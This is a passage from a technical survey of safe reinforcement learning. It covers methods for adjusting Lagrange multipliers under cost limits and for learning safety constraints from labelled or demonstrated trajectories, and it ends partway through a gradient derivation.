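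An algorithm has average-iterate convergence if a policy drawn at random from all its training rounds approaches the best return and meets the limit in expectation. It has last-iterate convergence if the final policy does so by itself. The standard guarantees for primal-dual methods cover only average-iterate convergence, but Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that practitioners usually deploy the final policy.

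A neural network does not jump to the best action at once, and its gradual learning causes a second type of oscillation. Suppose the probability p of choosing fast changes at a rate a(6 − λ), where a is the policy's learning rate, and λ changes at a rate η(p − 0.3). As long as p stays between 0 and 1, these equations give

$$\ddot p = -a\eta\,(p-0.3),$$

which is the equation of a frictionless spring. The price keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, so by the time the cost is back at the limit, the price is at its highest and pushes the cost too far down. The cost then stays low until the price has fallen back to 6, and the cycle repeats. Unlike the policy in the table, this one could rest at p = 0.3 if the price were exactly 6, but the update rule provides nothing to slow it down when it gets there.

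### PID control

Stooke and colleagues recognised the ordinary update as a familiar device from control engineering. A thermostat that sets its heating power by adding up all past temperature errors is an integral controller, and such controllers are prone to overshoot. The multiplier is likewise a running total of past violations. The usual remedy is to add a proportional term, which responds to the current error, and a derivative term, which responds to its trend. The result is PID control. With Δ = J_C − d, each round computes

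$$I \leftarrow \max(0,\, I+\Delta), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; K_P\Delta + K_I I + K_D\max(0,\, J_C - J_C^{\text{prev}})\bigr).$$

The designer chooses the three gains K_P, K_I and K_D. With K_P = K_D = 0, the rule reduces to the ordinary update.

In one example, the limit is 25 and the proportional, integral and derivative gains are 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1. The running total is 100, and the cost has just risen from 30 to 35. The new total is 110, so the price is 1.0 + 1.1 + 0.5 = 2.6. If the next batch costs exactly 25, the price drops to 1.1. With the integral term alone, it would have been 1.1 both times. The proportional term damps oscillations because it adds a term aK_P ṗ to the equation for p that opposes changes in p. The derivative term raises the price while the cost is rising, even if the cost is below the limit. It is zero when the cost falls, so it never slows an improvement.

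Stooke and colleagues ran their experiments on Safety Gym robots, from a simple point to a quadruped with twelve joints. The ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. In the button-pressing task, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at each of four cost limits between 50 and 200. Derivative control removed the overshoot in the same task but made the cost approach the limit more slowly. In four environments, the proportional term reduced the total violations over a training run for every K_I below 0.1. In the one environment where they plotted this total against the final return, the proportional term allowed high returns with lower violation totals than the ordinary multiplier could achieve.

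Multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the best multiplier λ ten times higher, so every gain needs retuning. To avoid this, they also rescale the cost gradient to the same length as the reward gradient, so that λ = 1 always gives reward and cost equal influence. With this change, training runs with rewards multiplied by 0.1, 1 and 10 were nearly identical.

PID control does not remove the tie between fast and slow at λ = 6. A policy that always takes the best action still switches between the two, whatever rule is used to adjust λ. The method works because real policies change gradually and can settle on a mixture.

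### Aiming at a moving limit

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID gains that work well on one task often fail on another. They use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which treats everything the controller cannot predict as a single disturbance, estimates it continuously and compensates for it. In training, the disturbance includes noise in the cost estimates and the effects of a changing policy.

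Their method also replaces the fixed limit with a target r(t) that starts at the current cost and falls smoothly to d:

$$\ddot r = -2c\,\dot r - c^2 (r-d),$$

where c sets the speed. If the cost starts steady at 60, the limit is 25 and c = 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 units of time, 32 after 30 and 26 after 50. With e = J_C − r for the gap between cost and target, the price is

$$\lambda = (k_p + \omega k_d)\,e + (k_d+\omega)\,\dot e + \omega k_p\!\int\! e\,dt - \ddot r .$$

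Here k_p and k_d are gains, and ω controls how quickly the disturbance estimate adapts. The formula is PID control of the gap to a moving target, plus a term for the target's acceleration. If the target stays at d, the formula is exactly PID control. The method therefore adds to PID control a moving target and a rule for choosing ω, which the algorithm estimates from the costs observed so far.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rule with four underlying reinforcement learning algorithms. The table gives the percentage of training during which the cost exceeded the limit, for a car that pushes an object and a racing car that drives to a goal.

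| Algorithm and task | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, pushing | 68.5 | 62.4 | 42.2 |
| PPO, racing car | 80.9 | 72.3 | 47.1 |
| TRPO, pushing | 54.9 | 44.8 | 29.1 |
| TRPO, racing car | 64.3 | 49.3 | 34.0 |
| DDPG, pushing | 65.5 | 52.4 | 47.4 |
| DDPG, racing car | 71.4 | 72.1 | 68.4 |
| TD3, pushing | 80.9 | 70.5 | 40.6 |
| TD3, racing car | 75.3 | 73.3 | 71.2 |

ADRC had the lowest violation rate in every row, though the improvement for DDPG and TD3 on the racing car is small compared with the variation between runs. Both additions seem to matter. In a separate PPO test on the racing car, the full method exceeded the limit 33.1% of the time, compared with 65.4% without the moving target and 54.1% without the ω component. PID control exceeded it 79.3% of the time. The method still needs some tuning, because raising c from 0.1 to 0.25 in the same task nearly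 doubled the violation rate to 62.8%.

The moving target deliberately permits violations early in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that forcing the cost down immediately makes the multiplier overshoot and causes more violations later. Accepting early violations is reasonable in a simulator, but less so if they damage something.

### Augmented Lagrangians

PID and ADRC change how the price responds to cost. An augmented Lagrangian changes the policy's objective as well, by adding a penalty on the square of the violation. For a policy that exceeds the limit, or falls below it by no more than λ/β, the objective is

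$$J_R - \lambda\,(J_C-d) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,(J_C-d)^2 ,$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. For costs further below the limit, the two penalty terms together stay constant, so the agent has no incentive to spend more of its allowance just to reduce the squared term. After each round of policy improvement, Lu and colleagues update the multiplier by

$$\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\!\Bigl(J_C-d,\; -\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\Bigr),$$

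which can never reduce it by more than half in one step.

The squared term removes the tie in the fast/slow task. The objective is now a downward-curving parabola in p, with a single maximum at p = 0.3 + (6 − λ)/β if that value lies between 0 and 1. With β = 10 and λ = 5, the best policy has p = 0.4, which raises the price λ to 5.5. The next policy has p = 0.35, which raises λ to 5.75, and the one after that has p = 0.325. The error halves each round, so the policy itself converges to p = 0.3 without averaging over rounds. But every policy along the way exceeds the limit, so last-iterate convergence does not make training safe.

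The squared term gives the policy update an effective multiplier of λ + β(J_C − d). The β(J_C − d) part, which depends on the current violation, acts much like the proportional term in PID control, except that it adjusts while the policy is still improving. Stooke and colleagues had noted that the two have a similar damping effect.

Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best return and of the limit after a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², provided that each round solves its policy problem accurately enough. For tasks with finitely many states and actions, the bound on total gradient evaluations, including those within each round, is proportional to 1/ε⁶, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 64. They prove a similar result for a simple family of parameterised policies, but not for neural networks. On a small grid task, their method settled smoothly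 while an ordinary primal-dual method kept oscillating. On continuous control tasks with neural networks, it performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization (Achiam and colleagues, 2017), so its main advantage so far is the guarantee.

### Computing the price afresh from each batch

All these methods carry the multiplier over from one round to the next. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead recomputes it from the latest batch of trajectories. For a fixed policy with average cost c and limit d, the Lagrangian depends on λ only through λ(d − c). The λ that minimises it is zero if c is below d and the largest permitted value if c is above d. A multiplier that jumps between those extremes would be useless for training.

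Adding λ²/(2κ) turns the jump into a ramp, λ = κ·max(0, c − d), up to the maximum. The constant κ sets how steep the ramp is. This price is still zero until the policy breaks the limit, so Yu and colleagues add another term that depends on individual trajectories. Their price minimises

$$\tau\log\mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\bigr] + \lambda(d-c) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\kappa},$$

where R and C are the return and total cost of a trajectory, and τ controls how strongly the first term favours trajectories that score well after the penalty. Between zero and the maximum, the solution satisfies λ = κ(c + m − d), where m is an average cost that gives those high-scoring trajectories more weight. If the most rewarding episodes are also the most harmful ones, m is larger than c and the price rises earlier.

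Suppose every episode has the same cost, so that m = c. With the paper's κ = 0.1 and a limit of 25, the price is zero up to a cost of 12.5, then rises to 1.5 at a cost of 20 and 2.5 at the limit, so the penalty begins well before a violation. The algorithm finds the minimum with 15 steps of a one-dimensional search, which adds about 1.5% to the computing time.

Yu and colleagues compared this method with PPO-Lagrangian on two simulated walking robots, both with a cost limit of 25. The share of training updates over the limit fell from 38.7% to 6.7% on the Ant and from 41.7% to 13.0% on the Walker2d. The average size of the violations fell by 94% on the Ant and 71% on the Walker2d. The multiplier changed about ten times as much per update as it did with PPO-Lagrangian, so the cost can stay steady even when the multiplier does not. The two methods' final rewards on the Ant were almost equal,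 at 3200 and 3206.

Some of the gain comes from leaving a margin, as the Ant's final cost averaged 19.7, well below the limit. To test whether the margin explains the whole improvement, the researchers built a variant that leaves the same margin when every episode has the same cost, but sets the price from the weighted average m alone and ignores the plain average c. The variant exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on the Ant, so taking the current average cost into account also helps. On the Swimmer, the full method still exceeded the limit in 27.1% of updates, compared with 74.1% for the variant.

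The method has no running total, which control engineers use to remove persistent error. Without it, the cost may settle above or below the limit. This is reflected in the paper's theory, where a larger κ tightens the bound on the final violation but loosens the bound on lost reward. The final policy is exactly optimal for only one value of κ, and calculating that value requires already knowing the best multiplier.

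### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier controls only the average harm over all starting states, so the policy can still be unsafe in a few of them. A stricter formulation limits the expected future harm from every state, which requires a separate multiplier λ(x) for each state. Continuous state spaces have infinitely many states, so a neural network has to compute λ(x) from the state.

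Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, use such a network and describe the optimal multipliers. As before, the multiplier is zero wherever the constraint holds with a margin. Where no safe action exists, for example because a car is already going too fast to brake in time, the multiplier grows without bound. They cap it, since no penalty can make those states safe. They also update the multiplier network less often than the policy, as with a single multiplier.

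The simplest way to train the network is gradient ascent on its parameters, which raises the price where harm exceeds the limit and lowers it where harm is below. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for state-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why this oscillates more than adjusting a single multiplier does. A network generalises, so raising the price inside a hazard also raises prices in the safe area nearby. And once the policy learns to avoid a hazard, new data from there becomes scarce, so the network may lose the high price it had learned, and the policy may then return to the hazard.

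Their method, ALaM, turns the update into a regression problem. If F(x) is the expected future harm from state x, measured relative to the limit, each state gets a target price

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(x) = \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda(x)+\rho F(x)\bigr),$$

and the network learns to match the targets by minimising the squared error. The coefficient ρ also sets the strength of a squared penalty in the policy's objective, as in an augmented Lagrangian.

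Suppose a hazardous state has a price of 2 and F = 0.4, and a nearby safe state has a price of 0 and F = 0. With ρ = 5, their targets are 4 and 0. A step that raises the first price also raises the second to, say, 1. Gradient ascent moves each price in proportion to F, which is zero at the safe state, so nothing there pushes the price back down. Regression pushes it down because it is now 1 above its target. The first gradient step is the same in both methods wherever the target is positive. Regression makes the correction in later steps, as long as the targets stay fixed while the network learns them. ALaM takes five gradient steps after every 200 policy updates.

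Zhang and colleagues tested ALaM on eight tasks, with five runs each. They allowed a small amount of expected harm, 0.1 by default, to keep the policy from becoming too cautious. ALaM had the best overall balance of return and harm among the methods they compared. A version that kept the squared penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent oscillated more, which supports the case for regression. The learned prices also made physical sense, as the high-price region around obstacles widened when the robot's speed increased, in line with its longer braking distance. The convergence proof is less informative because it assumes that the network can represent any price function exactly, and that return is a concave function of the policy and harm a convex one. Neural-network policies do not generally satisfy the concavity and convexity conditions.

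### How automatic updates compare with the best fixed price

Spoor and colleagues compared update rules with a good fixed multiplier, found by brute force, whereas most of these papers compare update rules with one another. On four navigation tasks and four tasks in which a robot runs under a speed limit, they trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers between 0.1 and 10, ten times each, and plotted the returns against the costs. These curves estimate the return-cost frontier, which is the best return available at each level of cost. The study took 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor time.

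With a cost limit of 25, the best fixed multiplier ranged from 0.73 in one navigation task to 4.33 in another, even though the gradients were rescaled as Stooke and colleagues recommend. Lowering the limit to 10 in the second task raised the best multiplier to 7.95. Results also differed considerably between runs with the same multiplier, so a value that works in one run may fail in another.

The frontiers had different shapes too. When a robot circled inside a boundary, the return rose steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levelled off, so a limit of 150 barely constrains the agent. In the button-pressing task, the slope was roughly constant. For the Hopper, a one-legged robot, the curve was steep up to a cost of 25, flatter up to about 300, and then steep again. A true frontier cannot have this shape, because choosing at random between the policies at either end of the flatter stretch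 would do better than the policies on it. The flatter stretch probably reflects imperfect training or the smoothing of noisy results.

They then compared the fixed price with the ordinary update and with PID control. The table shows the average return at a limit of 25, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task | Fixed price | Result at fixed price | Ordinary update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | 46.1 (23.4) |
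| Goal | 2.31 | 23.8 (25.5) | 22.8 (25.5) | 24.7 (30.8) |
| Button | 4.33 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7) | 5.4 (24.9) |
| Push | 0.73 | 5.0 (28.1) | 4.4 (25.4) | 5.5 (20.4) |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 1292 (6.3) | 1683 (24.5) | 1444 (26.6) |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 2669 (3.0) | 3128 (22.6) | 3132 (29.8) |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 2862 (4.8) | 2746 (22.3) | 2965 (16.8) |
| Ant | 1.28 | −2602 (0.5) | 3387 (27.8) | 3332 (18.6) |

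The fixed price often left the cost far from the limit, even after a search of 250 runs per task. Each task also had a second limit, 10 for navigation and 400 for running, which makes sixteen comparisons. The ordinary update kept the average cost within the limit in twelve of them, while PID control and the fixed price each did so in nine. Among the methods that met the limit, the ordinary update had the highest return in seven cases, PID control in six and the fixed price in two. In the remaining case, no method met the limit. Adjusting the price automatically is therefore at least as good as searching for a fixed one, and neither the ordinary update nor PID control is clearly better than the other.

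This is weaker evidence against PID control than it seems. Spoor and colleagues tested only one setting, with proportional and integral gains of 0.0001 and no derivative term, whereas Stooke and colleagues had used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1. With such a small proportional gain, the controller has very little damping and behaves much like the ordinary update. Spoor and colleagues describe their setting as the most common one in practice, so the result may show how PID control performs as people typically use it, though not how well it can perform.

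The method that looks best at one limit may well not be best at another, so their main recommendation is to test every method at several limits, some on a steep part of the frontier and some on a flat part. For the Hopper, they suggest limits of 5, 200 and 400.

### Breaking the limit while learning

In *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019) raise the more basic objection that the multiplier method does not guarantee safe policies during training, even if the final policy is safe. At any point in training, the multiplier may be too low, and the best policy for that multiplier may be unsafe. They conclude that the method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial.

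Constraint violations during training matter more when a robot learns on real equipment or keeps learning after deployment, because they can cause real damage. In a simulator, they only waste computing time.

None of the remedies fully resolves the objection. PID control reduced the total violation over training, but the policy still has to exceed the limit before the proportional and integral terms respond, and the derivative term responds only after the cost has risen. With ADRC, the cost was over the limit for 29% to 71% of training in the main comparison. Yu and colleagues reported the lowest rates, 6.7% on the Ant and 13.0% on the Walker2d, but on different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank the two methods. The augmented Lagrangian guarantee covers only the final policy.

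A designer can also train with a stricter limit than the real one. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility because individual runs often broke the limit even when the average over ten runs met it. Tightening the limit reduces return only a little where the frontier is flat, but a lot where it is steep.

Chow and colleagues propose correcting each policy update, or each action, so that the policy stays within a set that their theory shows to be safe. This keeps every intermediate policy within the limit if the networks that estimate future costs are accurate. Because those networks make errors, Chow and colleagues add a fallback update that only reduces cost, and they claim only that the policy nearly satisfies the limit. Filters that block unsafe actions take a similar approach, but they require the unsafe actions to be known before the agent tries them.

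## Training a safety model from labelled behaviour

Every rule for adjusting the Lagrange multiplier uses the average cost of a batch of episodes. Finding that cost requires a formula or a measuring instrument, and neither exists for a side effect that nobody foresaw. People can often still recognise the harm. Someone who inspects the carpet after a delivery can say whether it is fine, scuffed or torn without knowing how many steps it takes to tear it. A safety model learns from these labels and then estimates the harm in episodes that nobody has inspected.

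*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning such constraints separately from the reward. It argues that a penalty may fail to deter an agent that expects a larger reward later, whereas a constraint can block the action. According to the paper, the main drawback is the extra burden on people, who have to understand which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. Labelling finished trajectories eases this burden somewhat, because the labeller only has to judge what happened.

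### From verdicts to a constraint

Low and colleagues sort complete trajectories into categories, such as no side effect, mild and severe. Each trajectory belongs to exactly one category, for example that of the worst thing that happened in it. Each category i has its own indicator C_i(τ), in place of the single C(τ) used earlier. Since nobody has a formula for it, the output of a trained network, Ĉ_i(τ), takes its place. This output lies between 0 and 1, and the method treats it as the probability that τ belongs to category i. The constraint becomes

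$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\,[\,\hat C_i(\tau)\,] \le d_i ,$$

which limits the estimated share of trajectories in category i. If the network gives four trajectories probabilities of 0.02, 0.01, 0.90 and 0.03 of being severe, the estimated share is 24%. With a limit of 5%, the multiplier for severe side effects would rise.

Each category can have its own limit and multiplier, so a designer could allow mild side effects in 10% of episodes and severe ones in 1%. Low and colleagues use a single limit in their navigation and heating tasks, requiring at least 95% of trajectories to have no side effect. This caps mild and severe cases together at 5%, so a severe case counts the same as a mild one.

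No policy could meet a limit of exactly zero with a network like this, because the network's probabilities are always above zero. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which learns its constraint from expert demonstrations, has the same problem and uses a positive limit instead.

### The recurrent classifier

Trajectories differ in length, but an ordinary network takes a fixed number of inputs. A recurrent network reads a trajectory one step at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Low and colleagues use a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a design from 2014. At step t it takes the current state and action, together with the previous hidden state h_{t−1}, and computes

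$$h_t = (1-z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot \tilde h_t ,$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The list h̃_t contains proposed new values between −1 and 1, and the gate z_t, between 0 and 1, sets how far each entry moves towards its proposal. Trained weights determine both from the current input and the previous hidden state. A gate near 0 preserves an old value, and a gate near 1 overwrites it.

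This is enough to count steps in the navigation task's dirty zone, where the second step makes a side effect mild and the fourth makes it severe. Suppose one entry of the hidden state starts at 0. Its gate is 0 outside the zone and 0.5 inside, where the proposal is 1. After one, two, three and four steps in the zone, the entry is 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and 0.9375, however much time passes between visits. One threshold between 0.5 and 0.75 and another between 0.875 and 0.9375 separate the three categories. The heating task depends on the longest run of consecutive steps above 21°C, so the entry would have to return to 0 whenever the room cools to 21°C, and a second entry would have to store the longest run so far.

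Training has to find weights that make these gates count the right thing, so the designer doesn't need to know in advance what that is. However, the count stays inside the classifier, and the policy still chooses each action from the current state alone.

After the last step, an output layer turns the final hidden state into a score u_i for each category. The softmax function converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

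$$\hat C_i(\tau) = \frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}} .$$

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −ln Ĉ_k(τ), where k is the labelled category. If the network gives a trajectory probabilities of 0.70 for none, 0.25 for mild and 0.05 for severe, the loss is 0.36 for a label of none, 1.39 for mild and 3.00 for severe, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when each output equals the true frequency of that category among trajectories that look the same to the network. This justifies treating the outputs as probabilities, although a network trained on limited data can be overconfident.

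The classifier in the continuous tasks has two hidden layers of 64 units and trains on batches of 100 trajectories. Dropout randomly switches off half the units during training. Low and colleagues recommend it partly because it helps keep outputs from getting very close to 0 or 1, which would leave almost no gradient for training the policy later.

### Where the labels come from and how many it takes

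To collect trajectories, Low and colleagues first trained an agent to maximise reward without giving it information about the side effects, then labelled the behaviour it had produced during training. This imitates what might happen in practice, where a system operates for a while before someone notices the harm and people go back through the records.

Using records from throughout training matters because the finished agent's behaviour may vary too little. In the navigation task, an agent trained only for reward eventually caused side effects almost every time, so its final behaviour would have given the classifier hardly any harmless examples. Even the full set of records may contain few trajectories like those of a safety-conscious agent, such as an efficient path that passes just outside the dirty zone.

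The labelling effort depended heavily on whether the harm involved history.

| Task | What each label covers | Labels | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | One state and action | about 1,700 | close to 100% |
| Driving | One state and action | about 3,500 | close to 99% |
| Navigation | A whole trajectory | close to 200,000 | around 99% |
| Heating | A whole trajectory | close to 200,000 | around 99% |

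The first two tasks take place in grid worlds, where a single state and action determine the harm, and an ordinary network with two layers of 32 units was sufficient. In the continuous tasks, each trajectory has many steps but only one label, so the classifier has to learn which steps mattered.

At ten seconds per trajectory, 200,000 labels would take one person about 556 hours, or fourteen working weeks. A program can do the labelling in these experiments because the side effects are defined by simple rules about step counts. But a designer who had such a program would already know what the harm was. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn a history-dependent rule from labels, but not that people could realistically supply that many labels.

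Training on labelled behaviour gives the designer a safety model that is separate from the task. When a new side effect appears, the designer can add labelled trajectories and retrain the classifier without changing the state space, the transition model or the reward, though the policy still needs retraining against the new classifier. This separation is useful because changing the reward of a deployed system requires extensive testing for new risks, as Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) point out in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*.

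### Categories or numeric penalties

Saisubramanian and colleagues also keep the safety model separate, but theirs predicts a numerical penalty, which in their experiments is 5 for a mild side effect and 10 for a severe one. The agent collects feedback on individual actions and fits a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to estimate the penalty in situations it has no feedback on. It then replans using these estimates.

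The planner gives priority to the task and minimises the penalty only within the slack, which is the amount of expected reward the agent may give up. If the side effects are avoidable, an algorithm finds the necessary slack by disabling every harmful action and measuring how far the best return falls. In the carpet example, if every step on the carpet counts as harm, the best return falls from 14 to 6, so the slack is 8. A constrained MDP instead maximises reward subject to a limit on harm.

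The planner never adds the penalties to the task reward, so only their ratio matters, and multiplying them all by ten would change nothing. Penalties of 5 and 10 mean that two mild side effects are as bad as one severe one. This weakens Low and colleagues' objection that someone has to choose the penalties and that it is unclear how.

People don't always have to supply the numbers either. With approval feedback, a person accepts or rejects an action, and the software assigns the same fixed penalty to every rejected one. For comparison in the grid worlds, Low and colleagues used the strict version, which rejects any action with a side effect. When Saisubramanian and colleagues tested this version on tasks where some harm was unavoidable, its performance suffered because the agent could not tell mild harm from severe harm. Category labels preserve that distinction without a penalty scale. The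 designer still has to choose the limits d_i, but a limit such as "at most one severe incident in a hundred episodes" is easier to discuss than a penalty of 10.

The type of feedback also affects how much people have to do. Strict approval greatly reduced avoidable side effects with 500 samples, but people may find it hard to judge randomly chosen actions in isolation. Corrections, where a person watches the agent and steps in with an acceptable action, needed few samples but constant supervision. A third approach compared the agent's actions with human demonstrations and treated every mismatch as harmful. It did not always minimise harm, even with more demonstrations, because it had no information about states the demonstrations never reached. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) continues this work with both explicit and implicit feedback, and reports reductions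 in avoidable and unavoidable side effects in four simulated domains.

The more serious limitation is that each penalty applies to a single state and action. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their feedback method cannot handle harm that cannot be expressed as a sum of such penalties, which is the case the GRU classifier addresses. They also found that learning suffered in the box-pushing task when they removed the surface type from the features. The same action then seemed harmful on some occasions and harmless on others. A trajectory classifier would have the same problem if the surface could not be inferred from the recorded trajectory.

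### Learning from expert demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers a constraint from an expert's behaviour, without labels for harmful behaviour. It assumes that the reward is known and that the expert earned as much of it as the unknown constraint allowed, so if the expert passed up a more rewarding route, something on that route must be forbidden. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic version, in which a network estimates whether a trajectory is permitted and is trained to make the expert's trajectories as likely as possible.

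Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the constraint. In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), the constraint is a classifier that learns to distinguish the states the policy visits from those the expert visits. In the carpet example, the first policy goes straight across the carpet while the expert goes around it. The classifier marks the carpet as forbidden, and the next policy avoids it. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* trains its policy with PPO and a Lagrange multiplier, which works as before, using the cost from the constraint network.

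An expert may avoid something harmless. If the expert always goes all the way round, the corner route looks as forbidden as the straight one, even if a single step on the carpet does no damage. One labelled example of the corner route would show whether it is safe. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents a method that weighs caution against the chance of missing highly rewarding behaviour that may include unsafe steps.

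Separating the cost from its Lagrange multiplier is also difficult. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that recovering the cost requires the optimal multiplier, and finding that multiplier is equivalent to solving the original constrained problem. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) simplifies training by replacing a difficult optimisation step with an easier one, but the method is then no longer guaranteed to converge to a policy equivalent to the expert's.

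### Filling in the blanks of a formula

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about sequences, such as "the speed never exceeds 3". In *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (Yifru and Baheri, 2024), a designer writes the formula but leaves the numbers blank. The algorithm starts with ten safe and ten unsafe trajectories and searches for the numbers that best separate them. It then trains a policy with a multiplier, using a cost of 1 for each step that breaks the formula, and an expert labels 50 new trajectories from that policy. The cycle repeats until enough of the new trajectories are safe. On average, this took 6 rounds (roughly 320 labels) for a running robot with an unknown speed limit and 17 rounds (roughly 870 labels) for a navigation task with 16 unknown coordinates.

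These totals are tiny compared with 200,000 because the template leaves little to learn. But writing the template requires knowing which variables matter, and nobody knows that for an unforeseen side effect. The templates in these experiments also check each state separately, so they could not express a limit on the number of steps in a zone. Even a formula that fits all the labels can be wrong. For the running robot, the formula classified every labelled trajectory correctly, but its learned speed limit was 3.35 and the true limit was 3.21, so it would wrongly accept a robot running at 3.3.

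*ILCL* (2025) learns temporal-logic constraints from demonstrations instead of labels. It tests the constraints by training new policies under them in randomly generated environments, which is stricter than checking whether they fit the original demonstrations.

### Feedback on trajectories with a known limit

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) presents RLSF, a method in which an evaluator watches a trajectory, divided into segments, and marks a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. In simple tasks, one segment can cover the whole episode. RLSF needs neither a template nor an expert who can do the task, but it assumes that the cost limit is known and that every combination of state and action is inherently safe or unsafe.

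In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its steps. Over a long segment this product collapses towards zero, which makes training unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. If a state-action pair appears n_s times in safe segments and n_u times in unsafe ones, the ideal classifier estimates its probability of being safe as

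$$\hat p = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_u},$$

and the pair has a cost of 1 if this is below one half.

With error-free labels, an unsafe state-action pair never appears in a safe segment, so the ideal classifier always marks it as unsafe. It also marks some harmless pairs as unsafe. If the patch of floor just before the carpet appears in 30 safe segments and 70 unsafe ones, its estimated probability of being safe is 0.3, and it counts as unsafe. The learned cost can therefore be too high but not too low, provided that the labels cover every state and action. These overestimates can persist because a policy that avoids the wrongly marked area collects no new labels there.

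RLSF saves the evaluator effort by showing only trajectories with enough states that earlier feedback did not cover. In the seven tasks with one label per episode, it used between about 650 and 4,200 labelled trajectories. Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, and the one with the most labels used about 7,900 episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly eight million labels. A script that knew the true cost supplied all the labels. RLSF also cannot represent a hazard such as a carpet that tears on the agent's third step on it, since no single step on the carpet is inherently unsafe.

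*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) removes the need for a known limit. The evaluator only labels whether the behaviour so far is acceptable, and a recurrent network estimates how much each step contributed to a rejection. In six of the eight tasks compared, *TraCeS* used fewer labelled trajectories than RLSF, for example 2,749 instead of 4,349 for the HalfCheetah. These counts understate the effort, because a 1,000-step trajectory could receive a label every 20 steps, and both methods had already trained on an existing dataset.

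The paper also includes a small test in which a person labelled whether the HalfCheetah fell within 150 steps. Policies trained with 100 labelled trajectories per run avoided falls more often than those trained with RLSF. A fall is easy to see, but people may find it harder to agree on whether a lane change was too aggressive.

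## Passing gradients from the safety model through the environment to the policy

A trained classifier estimates how likely it is that a trajectory was harmful. To make later trajectories safer, the training algorithm needs the gradient of that estimate with respect to the policy's parameters. The parameters affect the estimate only through the trajectory. They determine the actions, the actions help determine the states, and the classifier takes the states and actions as input. Low and colleagues differentiate through this chain and call the method model-based gradient estimation (MBGE).

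### The reward term and the safety term

With one category of harm, the Lagrangian is J_R(π_θ) − λ(E[Ĉ(τ)] − d). Its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \nabla_\theta J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[\,\hat C(\tau)\,].$$

With several categories, there is one safety term for each, with its own multiplier.

Existing algorithms can handle the reward term. Low and colleagues list three suitable ones and use PPO because it found better solutions from fewer samples. The safety term lacks a structure that these algorithms rely on. Ordinary rewards and costs arrive step by step, and an action at step 80 cannot affect a cost at step 10, so the algorithm can credit each action with only the rewards and costs that follow it. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015) prove a general version of this rule in *Gradient Estimation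 Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, pairing each random choice with only the costs downstream of it. The safety model's output depends on the whole trajectory, so it is downstream of every action and the rule excludes nothing. PPO-Lagrangian also estimates a cost advantage from per-step costs, which the safety model does not provide.

Differentiating the classifier's average output over a recorded batch gives a zero gradient with respect to θ, because the recorded trajectories are fixed numbers and the classifier's output on them does not depend on θ. The score-function estimator avoids this problem by differentiating the probability of each trajectory, and the pathwise estimator avoids it by differentiating the trajectory itself.

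### Differentiating the probabilities

Let P_θ(τ) be the probability that the policy produces trajectory τ. The classifier's expected output is the sum of P_θ(τ)Ĉ(τ) over all trajectories (an integral, if states and actions are continuous). Only P_θ depends on θ. Since the derivative of log P is the derivative of P divided by P,

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[\hat C(\tau)] = \sum_\tau \hat C(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,\hat C(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\tau).$$

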